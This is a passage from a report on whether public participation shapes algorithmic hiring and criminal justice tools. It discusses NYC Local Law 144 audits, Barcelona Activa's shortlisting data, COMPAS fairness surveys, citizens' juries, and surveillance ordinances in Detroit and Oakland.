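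The study reports no change to the live system. The researchers had not yet calculated any of the metrics on Jobindex's recommendations. They planned to do that in later work, and to help the agency design the regular audits they expected under the EU's AI Act. In Arnstein's terms this is consultation, although the researchers call part of it co-design.

### Two European projects

Two EU-funded research projects tried to design tools around what people said. *Shifting Paradigms* (Puttick, Rigotti and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that one of them, BIAS, held in all nine of its partner countries. Participants discussed mock-ups of recruitment tools and raised problems that fairness metrics don't cover. They pointed out that some candidates raise their scores by pasting the job advert invisibly into their applications, and that software may reject people because it misread their CVs.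 They also worried that candidates with unusual careers would look like statistical errors, and that one model would shut out the same type of person everywhere, whereas several human evaluators might compensate for one another's biases.

BIAS then built a prototype that screens candidates by comparing them with past ones. For each new applicant it finds about ten similar people in the records and combines the decisions that the company made about them, giving more weight to the closest matches. The result is "shortlist", "longlist" or "negative". Similarity is a weighted sum:

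similarity = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + ... + wₙ × sₙ

Each s measures how similar two candidates are on one feature, such as education, and each w is the importance of that feature. If even the closest past candidates are not very similar, the system reports low certainty, and a person can look at the application more carefully. This addresses workshop participants' concern about unusual careers fairly directly.

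But the features and weights came from workshops and surveys with human resources staff at the project's industry partner. Job seekers were among the project's main stakeholders but did not set the weights. The staff rated university name, district and employment status highly, and Puttick and colleagues admit that all three could stand in for protected characteristics. The prototype also learns from past decisions. If the company used to reject people with gaps in employment, the ten past cases most similar to a new applicant with a gap will mostly be rejections, and the system will recommend rejecting that applicant too. Puttick and colleagues don't describe any use of the prototype in real hiring.

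The other project, FINDHR (Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation), used what job seekers had already written. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) sorts complaints from r/jobs, a large online forum, into a taxonomy that includes biased interactions, misinterpreted qualifications and the imbalance of power between applicants and employers. It then uses the taxonomy to suggest design choices for each stage of building a recruitment system.

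Reading a forum avoids some of the problems at Jobindex, since no agency picked the participants and nobody was being polite to an interviewer. But the people complaining online did not choose to take part in the research, and they had no chance to correct the researchers' interpretation. The research produced a conceptual framework that developers don't have to use.

In *Fairness, AI & recruitment*, Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga (2024) report mixed evidence on whether applicants want AI hiring tools. Some applicants associate AI with innovation and find employers that use it more attractive. In another study, participants knew that human evaluators were biased but still preferred to keep them involved. A better fairness metric would not necessarily satisfy those participants.

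### New York asks for comments

Public comment on a regulation can affect every employer in a city. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) was responsible for writing detailed rules on which tools the law covers and how auditors should measure bias.

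DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) contained the first draft of the rules. Anyone could comment online or by email, or speak for up to three minutes at a hearing planned for 11 a.m. on a Monday. The department received so many comments that it arranged a second hearing and delayed enforcement, according to JD Supra's *Happy Early New Year*.

Hardly any of the commenters seem to have been job seekers. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists the respondents in both rounds as employers, employment agencies, law firms, developers and advocacy organisations. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's web page for the second round, shows 19 online comments from senders such as the software company Workday, the Society for Human Resource Management, a hospital group, auditing firms and academics. Nobody on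 the page introduces themselves as a job seeker, though advocacy groups took up workers' interests.

The rules changed in several ways between the first draft and the final version.

| Provision | First draft, September 2022 | Final rule, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that assist a human decision | Covered if the score outweighs every other criterion, or overrules or modifies a conclusion based on other factors | Modifying a conclusion no longer counts |
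| Technical definition | Covers only tools that developers refined with cross-validation or with training and testing data | Drops this condition |
| Measure for tools that score people | Ratio of groups' average scores | Ratio of the shares of each group that score above the overall median |
| Auditor | Must not use or develop the tool | Must also have no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor |
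| People of unknown sex or race | No requirement | Auditor reports how many there are |
| Groups below 2% of the data | No exception | Auditor may leave them out of the ratios, with a reason |

The definition of a covered tool therefore became narrower in one respect and wider in another. Employers assess for themselves whether a tool is covered, and the definition is easy to avoid. If an AI score counts for 60% of a decision and an interview for 40%, the law applies. If each counts for 50%, the score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the law applies only if the employer uses the score to overrule other evidence.

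The law's scope had already been narrowed earlier, and by more. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the original proposal was meant to cover most automated hiring tools, while the final version covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) summarises Groves and colleagues' analysis of the public comments, which found that industry lobbying shaped both this definition and the choice to concentrate on race and sex and leave out age, disability and pregnancy. Age, one of the omitted characteristics, was the most common complaint in the Danish survey.

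### An average, a median and no pass mark

Comments most clearly affected the calculations. In the first round, the Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, objected to the ratio of average scores, according to DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It wanted a measure that accounted for how widely scores vary. If one group averages 50 and another 44, the ratio is 0.88 regardless of the spread. With a standard deviation of 24, the two groups overlap almost completely, but with a standard deviation of 6, the same gap is a full standard deviation and could exclude most of the lower group.

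The department replaced the average with the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that both measures can miss bias because neither looks at the whole range of scores. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply and 50 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, all of them could come from one group. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, an auditing company. The company also raised problems with the metric in the second round of comments, but the final rule kept it.

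Other requests failed too. The hospital group NYU Langone, which had received 368,536 applications in a year, asked for a healthcare exemption and complained about having to give ten business days' notice, but the notice period stayed. A vice president at the test company Talogy argued that an audit should consider whether a tool's scores are valid, and CDT (2022), a civil rights group, wanted tools to be job-related. Despite their quite different interests, both wanted tests to have something to do with the job. This is what matters most to a rejected applicant, but the required calculations don't measure it.

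Local Law 144 requires an audit and its publication but sets no pass mark. The final rule includes an invented audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool under this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Employers must tell candidates how to request an alternative selection process but need not offer one, which puts this requirement on the "informing" rung of Arnstein's ladder.

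### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others may not have broken the law, since an employer that has decided its tool isn't covered has nothing to publish, and outsiders can't tell which employers decided correctly. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, the level of the four-fifths guideline. But an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published audits probably make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

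Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, nearly all of which use software to manage job applications. The researchers could find no central collection kept by the city, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. A job seeker who wanted to compare employers would have had to repeat several hundred hours of work.

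Most of the audits reported no result below 0.8, but many had missing data on sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues show that the missing people could often have changed the result. In the example in the city's own rule, Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.84, but the calculation leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, and the rest did not affect the ratio, it would drop below 0.8.

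In the same example, the only printed ratio below 0.8 is for Native American and Alaska Native women. The auditor may leave them out because the 17 women make up less than 1% of the applicants. That is defensible, since selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 0.90. But if every audit ignores small groups, auditors will never find out whether tools consistently treat them badly. Auditors could combine data from several years or employers to get a large enough sample.

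In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

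The comments improved the rule. It makes the auditor's independence much clearer than the first draft did, which included an example that seemed to let a vendor audit its own product. DCWP says it made the revisions in response to issues raised in the comments. But commenting effectively meant reading a legal draft and proposing better wording or statistics, which gave an advantage to organisations that could pay someone to do it. Job seekers who wanted employers to give reasons for rejections had no clause to amend, because the draft didn't cover this.

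### Seven stages in Barcelona

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave open whether an audit should cover only the software or the whole process around it. An audit of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency in Barcelona, shows how much this choice matters. As part of FINDHR, Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy at the agency between 2017 and 2022. The agency's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send shortlists to employers.

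| Stage | Who or what decides | What the agency can't check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | Employer | Whether the requirements exclude people unfairly, because no protocol exists for reviewing them |
| 2. Assignment | Agency | Whether analysts make consistent decisions |
| 3. Search terms | Analyst | Which keywords the analyst chose |
| 4. Search | Analyst and TalentClue | How the platform matches and ranks people |
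| 5. Results | TalentClue | Who is missing from the results |
| 6. Shortlist | Analyst | Why the analyst picked or rejected someone |
| 7. Hiring | Employer | Most of what happens after the shortlist |

Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hiring figure is uncertain because the agency does not systematically collect outcomes from employers. An audit of only these overall figures would have missed the gaps that Galdón-Clavell found by separating the shortlisting results by type of job.

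| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

The gap was not significant in jobs paying less than €15,000. The platform also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries €1,147 lower on average, and this salary gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. A fairness criterion based on counting offers would not reveal this difference. In the 30-offer example, the 20–10 split gives both groups the same selection rate even if all ten of group B's jobs are part-time.

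Age mattered as well. Among people aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. People over 55 were absent from the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether they had never registered, searches had excluded them, or someone had removed them while cleaning the data.

She argues that a New York audit would have declared this system fair. That seems to slightly understate New York's rule, which compares the rates at which a tool moves people forward, not only the final hires. In 2017, analysts shortlisted roughly 18% of candidates, and the gap between the rates for men and women was about 6.5 percentage points. With similar numbers of men and women, that implies a ratio of about 0.7, which a New York audit could have found if the law had covered the platform. By 2022 the gap was below 1.3 points, although analysts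 were then shortlisting only about 9%. But she is right that an audit limited to sex, race and ethnicity would have missed the absence of everyone over 55, and that pooling all the jobs would have hidden the difference between full-time and part-time work.

The audit can't establish what caused the gaps. Employers' requirements, the platform's ranking, the analysts' choices and differences between candidates could all have contributed. Barcelona Activa's data did not include candidates' skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified men and women, as most of the people at Jobindex wanted. An agency that adopted their criterion would first have to record who was qualified for each vacancy and decide who makes that judgment.

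Interviews alone would not have uncovered most of this. Job seekers in Barcelona can't see the vacancies an analyst passed them over for, and those in Denmark can't see the jobs they ranked too low for. A panel given the seven stages could ask more useful questions than one given only a list of metrics. It might start with the search form in TalentClue, which lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. The agency keeps no record of whether they do.

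## What happened when the public was consulted on criminal justice systems?

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release on bail, how to sentence people and whom to parole. Most of the evidence about public opinion on these scores comes from online surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, reports a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 42% of Americans found it acceptable to score people up for parole and 56% did not. It also covers a 2024 study by Kim and Peng, in which Americans generally preferred human judges to AI ones, although racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI more than the majority did.

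Those answers don't show what people object to. Other researchers have asked which facts a score should use, which errors it should equalise and whether a court should use one at all.

### Which facts about a defendant are fair to use?

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues told 576 Americans that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a computer program to help make bail decisions. Participants then judged ten kinds of information that the program, COMPAS, collects, each with an example from its questionnaire. The answers reported here are from the 196 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

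| Information | Example question | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Is the charge a violent felony? | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | How often have you violated parole? | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | Did you use hard drugs as a juvenile? | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and home | Do you have trouble paying bills? | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | Can you sweet-talk people? | 46% | 44% |
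| Criminal attitudes | May a hungry person steal? | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | Is there much crime near you? | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | How many friends have been arrested? | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | Do you often feel left out? | 23% | 70% |
| Education and school behaviour | What were your grades in high school? | 21% | 71% |

The other 380 participants, whose demographics were closer to the census, ranked the ten similarly but disagreed with one another more.

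A majority thought half of COMPAS's inputs were unfair, though none of them is race or sex. When a pilot survey asked for reasons, people mentioned relevance in 74% of their answers, far more often than discrimination. Equalising COMPAS's error rates would not satisfy someone who thinks school grades have no place in a bail hearing. Objections to an input can lead to changes, however. Narayanan mentions that British police changed their Harm Assessment Risk Tool after critics complained that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

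Participants also rated each input on eight properties, including its relevance, its privacy and whether it could cause a defendant to breach bail. A single formula based on these ratings correctly predicted 88% of the fairness judgments. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason alike about fairness and disagree mostly about facts, which data might one day settle. That seems optimistic. Each participant judged fairness and rated the properties in one sitting, so someone who disliked a question could have rated it irrelevant to be consistent. Criminologists also still disagree about whether bad neighbourhoods cause crime, despite having plenty of data.

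Approval of using criminal history seems solid, because it also appeared in a different kind of study. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 234 Americans, of whom 91.5% would let a risk tool use criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6% race. In the main task, participants saw pairs of real Maryland defendants with very similar records, one labelled high-risk and the other low-risk. When they saw only the criminal records, they called the different labels fair 54% of the time. Individual fairness would suggest calling them unfair, but people may have assumed that one extra conviction justified the difference. The researchers also paid a bonus meant to encourage common-sense judgments, which could have led participants to guess what others would say.

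Opposition to using race is less firm than that 6% suggests. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, by Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, reports a 2020 survey of 1,009 American adults. Some participants chose between a pretrial tool that ignored race and one that considered it, with no further information, and 90% preferred the tool that ignored it. Others first read an argument that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go. Three prior arrests would then indicate less risk for a Black defendant than for a white one, and a tool that ignored race would overestimate the Black defendant's risk. This group had no statistically significant preference for ignoring race. The argument shifted preferences by about as much in separate samples of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers.

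Each of these two groups had only about 60 people in the main survey, and the passage gave only one side of the argument. A rebuttal might have moved them back. Even so, a court that reported the 90% as the public's settled view would mislead people.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on bail with 595 Americans, some of whom read that courts had long discriminated against marginalised groups. Reading this did not detectably change participants' opinions of a tool that gave members of those groups a better chance of release than other defendants with similar charges and records. White participants rated that tool about as badly as one that favoured privileged groups, while other participants rated it about as well as one that treated everybody equally.

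The two results are compatible if people distinguish correcting a mistake from compensating for an injustice. Participants in Nyarko and colleagues' study read a passage explaining why the same arrest record could mean different things for different people. Many of those who then chose the tool that used race said it would predict better, and hardly any said they wanted more Black defendants released. In Lima and colleagues' study, the tool favoured one of two people whose records were described as similar, and nothing suggested that either record was misleading.

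### Why two surveys found different favourites

Surveys about fairness metrics seem to contradict each other more directly. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed 100 Mechanical Turk workers two algorithms' predictions for ten defendants, along with what each defendant went on to do. Participants picked the more discriminatory algorithm in up to 20 such comparisons, and software chose each new pair to narrow down which metric they were following. The software matched 80% of participants to demographic parity.

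In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked each of 502 workers to choose between two bail models, each of which was equal for Black and white defendants in one respect and unequal in another. Of those choosing between equal false positive rates and equal accuracy, 54% to 57% preferred equal false positive rates and 15% to 18% preferred equal accuracy. Harrison and colleagues also report that people preferred equal false positive rates to equal chances of bail (demographic parity).

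This is partly because Srivastava and colleagues never tested that choice. Their main experiment tested whether people's choices matched demographic parity, equal accuracy or one of two other error measures, but not equal false positive rates. They included that metric only in a separate run without demographic parity, in which most participants didn't clearly follow any of the options. Harrison and colleagues' survey found a significant preference for equal false positive rates over equal chances of bail (47% to 16%) only when the unequal model disadvantaged white defendants. When it disadvantaged Black defendants, there was no significant preference.

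How the tools are displayed may also affect people's answers. In an invented example like those Srivastava and colleagues showed participants, two tools assess five Black and five white defendants. Three of the Black defendants and one of the white defendants go on to reoffend.

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants flagged | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| White defendants flagged | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
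| Black non-reoffenders flagged | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| White non-reoffenders flagged | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Each tool is right about four of the five people in each group. Tool 1 satisfies demographic parity, and Tool 2 has equal false positive rates. You can see at a glance that Tool 2 flags only Black defendants, but you have to compare each flag with what the person later did to notice that Tool 1 treats a white defendant unfairly. Harrison and colleagues had already calculated the rates and showed them as bars.

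The extra effort can't be the whole explanation, though. Srivastava and colleagues gave another 20 people the calculated disparities for the crime scenario, and the answers of 17 still matched demographic parity. The question was also different, and people can think one tool is more discriminatory but still want a court to use it because it jails fewer people by mistake.

Harrison and colleagues found nothing close to unanimity on any choice in their survey. They warn developers against settling such a trade-off with a poll, because a decision by bare majority would leave many people unhappy and a choice between two models leaves out the option of using neither.

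### The people missing from the samples

The respondents were rarely defendants or their families. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with a bachelor's degree. Srivastava and colleagues note that their participants had no personal stake in the choice of algorithm and might have answered differently if they had.

Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, tried harder to recruit people with experience of the criminal justice system. They recruited some of their 329 participants because those people had told the survey platform that they had been in prison, been a victim of crime or served on a jury. Only 14.6% (about 48 people) had attended a bail hearing, and some of them may have been there as lawyers, relatives or spectators. Personal experience was nevertheless related to which inputs people considered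 fair, as were political views. Left-leaning participants were generally less willing to accept the inputs. A panel can therefore be balanced by race and sex and still give a misleading picture of what defendants think.

Interview studies have often relied on people who work with defendants. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), researchers interviewed 18 people, mainly from the Chicago area, about an algorithm that predicts crime and can reveal bias in police enforcement. Seven worked directly with people affected by the criminal justice system, but only two had been affected themselves. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) describes defendants as underrepresented in this research and was designed to gather their views. Its other interviewees included a public defender in San Francisco, who would know a great deal about what happens to defendants but would not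 be jailed because of a wrong score.

More recently, *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (2026) asked people who had been in prison what technology for parole could be, a broader question than whether an existing score should equalise its false positives.

### Five days to think about it

Another weakness of surveys is that participants have only a few minutes to form an opinion. Citizens' juries try to solve this. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office) and national institute for AI (the Alan Turing Institute) used two juries to find out when people want AI decisions explained. Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days, heard from expert witnesses and discussed the evidence before voting.

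The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and selecting offenders for rehabilitation. In each case they weighed a more accurate system against one that could explain its decisions better. They put accuracy first for strokes and kidneys, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

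The difference makes sense. Someone having a stroke needs the right treatment quickly and has little use for the reasons behind it. An offender refused rehabilitation or a rejected job applicant may want to show that the system had a fact wrong, or learn what to change before trying again. Courts and employers would therefore be wrong to adopt a general public preference for accuracy.

The juries informed the guidance on explaining AI decisions that the two organisations published in 2020. But the organisers had chosen the question. Jurors could vote for a system that provided explanations when selecting offenders, but they were not asked whether an AI system should select them at all.

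### Pennsylvania's unpopular tool

People raised that objection at public hearings in Pennsylvania, where a 2010 law required the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk assessment tool for judges. The commission worked on it for most of a decade. Critics of its proposals, including civil rights groups and defence lawyers, argued at the hearings that criminal records partly reflect where police make arrests, and that a person's sentence should depend on what they did, not on what similar people had gone on to do.

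The commission changed the tool in response but didn't abandon it. The version it adopted in 2019 identifies people whose predicted risk is unusually high or low and suggests that the judge get more information, usually a background report, before sentencing them. The judge can ignore the suggestion.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 15 criminal court judges, along with probation officers and current and former commission staff. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the risk tool. One reason was that changes the commission had made under pressure left it providing little information. Counties also had their own habits about when to order background reports, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. The judges who agreed to be interviewed were probably more familiar with risk tools than most, so the interviews are unlikely to exaggerate how little judges in general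 knew about this one.

The study's consultants included a formerly incarcerated person and someone who supports prisoners and their families. One person consulted worried that the tool would make judges more likely to ignore the humanity and circumstances of the people they sentenced, and suggested finding out whether judges were aware of this danger.

Whether the hearings worked depends on what the critics wanted. If they wanted to prevent scores from lengthening sentences, they came close to succeeding, because nobody uses the tool. But the state spent years working on it, and defendants gained nothing from that work. Many critics had also argued about whether the state should predict crime when it sentences people. The commission responded by making the prediction less prominent, which didn't address that question.

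### Testimony in Detroit, a required review in Oakland

Detroit's residents had their say on facial recognition after the police had the technology. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, analysed official and community documents from Detroit and Oakland. In 2017 Detroit signed a facial recognition contract with DataWorks Plus without asking the public or getting the council's approval. Police used the software with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses.

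Civil rights groups organised against it, and residents testified at several council hearings. On September 29, 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the council that police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied, in effect, that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool. The council renewed the contract.

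Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a criticism of racial surveillance as just another preference about public safety, as part of a wider theory about how official records filter out such dissent. A defender of the vote could say that the council heard the objection and disagreed. Crime victims are affected people too, and those who testify at a hearing may not represent the city. That defence would be stronger if the council had voted before police started using the software, but by 2020 they had used it for three years, and refusing meant taking it away.

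The campaign did lead to a 2021 Detroit ordinance, which requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. In "exigent circumstances", or emergencies, police can go ahead without the council's prior approval. Petty objected that the police would define an emergency themselves and that the council would approve extensions in closed session. By then she described herself as "beyond exhausted".

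A lawsuit later led to tighter rules on how police use the software. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he didn't commit, after a false facial recognition match. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone. Detroit kept the technology. The settlement addressed the harm that one wrongly arrested man could prove in court, but not Petty's complaint, which would apply even if every match were correct.

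After Oakland residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port, the council created a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. A later ordinance requires the council to consider the commission's recommendation before it approves any new surveillance technology. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed a law of this general type.

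The commission advises but can't veto a purchase, so on Arnstein's ladder it is nearer to placation than to partnership. It still has more influence than the speakers in Detroit had in 2020, because the police can't lawfully skip it and the council has to justify its decision against a stated test.

That influence depends on getting information. In 2021 Secure Justice, an advocacy group led by the commission's chair, sued the city, alleging that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by not providing documents the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to follow up with city departments. A legal right to review a system is much less useful if reviewers have to sue for the documents. The ordinance at least gave them grounds to sue, which Detroit residents didn't have when their city signed its contract in 2017.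 Oakland was still producing annual surveillance reports for its council in 2024.

### Objecting to the prediction

A better metric would not satisfy many of the people in these surveys and hearings. Harrison and colleagues asked participants whether they would prefer a human judge to either of the models they had compared. In eight of the 12 versions of the survey, participants showed a significant preference for the judge, with 58% to 81% choosing one. No version showed a significant preference for a model. Even among people who thought neither model was biased, about half preferred the judge.

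People could consider a model fair without preferring it to a judge. The most popular model in the survey ignored race and gave Black defendants a better chance of bail than white ones. Although 81% of those who saw it called it mostly or completely fair, only 44% of them would choose a model over a judge. The ability to consider each case individually appeared in 77% of the explanations people gave for preferring a judge, and the view that judges were more accountable or more ethical appeared in 29%.

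The objection to judging people by statistics is one of several. Critics of "precrime", Narayanan's term for jailing people over what they might do, say it does not treat defendants as responsible people who can choose to obey the law, and that it shifts the justice system from rehabilitating people to confining them. Others object to its effects on communities that already have many members in prison, or to the difficulty of challenging a score that nobody can explain.

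Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, argued that using COMPAS in his sentencing violated his right to due process because the formula was a trade secret. He also argued that the tool improperly considered his sex. As Nyarko and colleagues explain, the state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It held that a tool could consider sex to make its predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that his sex had affected his sentence. That is hard to show without seeing the formula.

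Supporters of risk scores reply that judges make predictions too. With or without a score, a judge who sets bail has to guess whether the defendant will come back to court or commit another crime, and may guess badly or with prejudice. HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* (2023) explains that proponents believe the tools could reduce unnecessary detention, while civil rights groups warn that they may build in racial disparities and lead to harsher restrictions on vulnerable people. Some of Harrison and colleagues' participants agreed with the proponents, including one who wrote that human beings are "biased and easily manipulated".

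Supporters also point out that outsiders can audit a scoring tool. It applies the same formula to everyone, so anyone with the data can count its mistakes, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. A judge's intuition is much harder to check, because two judges rarely see the same defendant and neither writes down a probability.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that human judges are fairer, but it has two limits. First, an audit can only check predictions about people who were released. If a court detains someone because of a high score, nobody finds out whether they would have returned for trial, so mistaken detentions, which do the most harm, are the hardest mistakes to count. Second, someone who thinks it is wrong to jail people for what they might do objects to a judge's guess as much as to a score, and measuring how often the guess is right doesn't address that objection.

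How the state uses a prediction may matter more than who makes it. One of Harrison and colleagues' models wrongly denied bail to 35% of the defendants who would have returned to court, whatever their race. Out of 1,000 such defendants, 350 would go to jail by mistake. One participant called the model unbiased but still thought its error rate was high. If the court instead used the same score to decide who gets a text reminder of their hearing and a lift to the courthouse, the same 350 errors would mean unnecessary messages and car journeys. A survey that asks only which error rates to equalise would not show which of these uses defendants would accept.

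## Does participation change the system that gets built?

Good evidence that participation changed a system consists of a record of what participants asked for, a later change that matches the request, and a reason to think the change wouldn't have happened anyway. An employer that holds workshops with job seekers and then changes its hiring tool will probably credit the workshops, but sometimes its lawyers had already asked for the same change.

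The hardest thing to show is that participation caused a change in the system. The most convincing test would compare two teams building the same tool, one with a panel of job seekers and one without. This is expensive, and nobody did it in the cases below. A cheaper substitute is for the employer to publish its plans before the first meeting, so that anyone can compare them with what it builds. This will still miss some influence, because a team that expects an angry meeting may drop its worst idea beforehand, and the minutes will contain no request for the change.

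Participation can also change a system without much effect on its decisions. Suppose a panel persuades the employer to remove age from its tool, but the tool still uses years of experience and the date of each qualification. The employer can run both versions on the same 1,000 applicants. If 97 of the 100 people on the old shortlist are also on the new one, removing age has hardly changed who gets an interview.

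It matters, too, which decision changed.

| What changes | A request from job seekers | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Tell applicants why they scored badly | The screens before and after |
| Inputs | Ignore gaps in employment | Shortlists of the same people with and without that input |
| Fairness criterion | Keep women's selection rate at 90% of men's or higher | The written criterion, and test results against it |
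| Decision to deploy | Don't let software rank people | A dated decision not to use the tool, with reasons |

An employer can grant every request a panel makes about a hiring tool's interface without changing who gets hired. If the panel gets the tool withdrawn, the employer has to treat every applicant differently, although whatever replaces it could be worse.

### Eighty papers and 131 projects

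Most published projects have let participants influence the interface and little else. In all 80 research papers that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, participants helped shape the user interface, for example by commenting on how a system explains its results. Only eight projects let them influence the type of model, its input features, what it optimises or the cut-off for a decision, and none let them rule out AI.

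That zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. They searched for work on designing AI systems, and if participants had talked a team out of building one, there would probably have been no paper to find. The figure of eight is more informative, because it suggests that once a team has committed to building something, it usually doesn't let participants give input on the model. Participants may have changed the model in fewer than eight projects, since the figure includes any project that allowed such input, even if it had no effect.

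Participants could rarely check whether the project team had taken their advice, or object if it hadn't. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. In 57 of the 68 projects that used methods such as interviews and role-play to learn about preferences or values, the team met participants only once, so they couldn't find out what it did with their advice. One of the 12 researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought that was better than nothing.

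*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection of 131 participatory AI projects from around the world, looks more encouraging. The largest category is community-led projects, with 39, followed by 26 that used co-design and 22 in which people took part in governance. Only six are public consultations.

This doesn't mean that consultation has become rare, because the atlas includes only projects with a documented mechanism through which affected people, their representatives or frontline staff can influence decisions. Mushkani excludes user testing that gives people no such influence, so many of the 80 papers would presumably not qualify. A documented mechanism also shows only that people could have influenced a decision, not that they did.

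The atlas also records the stages at which people took part. A project can list several.

| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Collecting data | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Training the model | 16 | 12% |
| Developing the model | 9 | 7% |

Just nine projects list participation in model development, even though the collection selects for influence. That is a slightly smaller share than the eight in 80 that Delgado and colleagues found. The high figure for defining the problem is more promising, since people who help define a problem may get the chance to say that it doesn't need AI, although the label alone isn't enough to tell whether they had that chance.

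Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, and four countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the projects. Organisations with a communications team are also easier to find than others. The more useful contribution may be a minimum standard for claims about participation. A record should state the stage of development, who took part, which decisions they influenced and how their input became a decision. Many organisations can meet the first two requirements by counting meetings and attendees, but the other two are much harder.

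### Fourteen partnerships, two working tools

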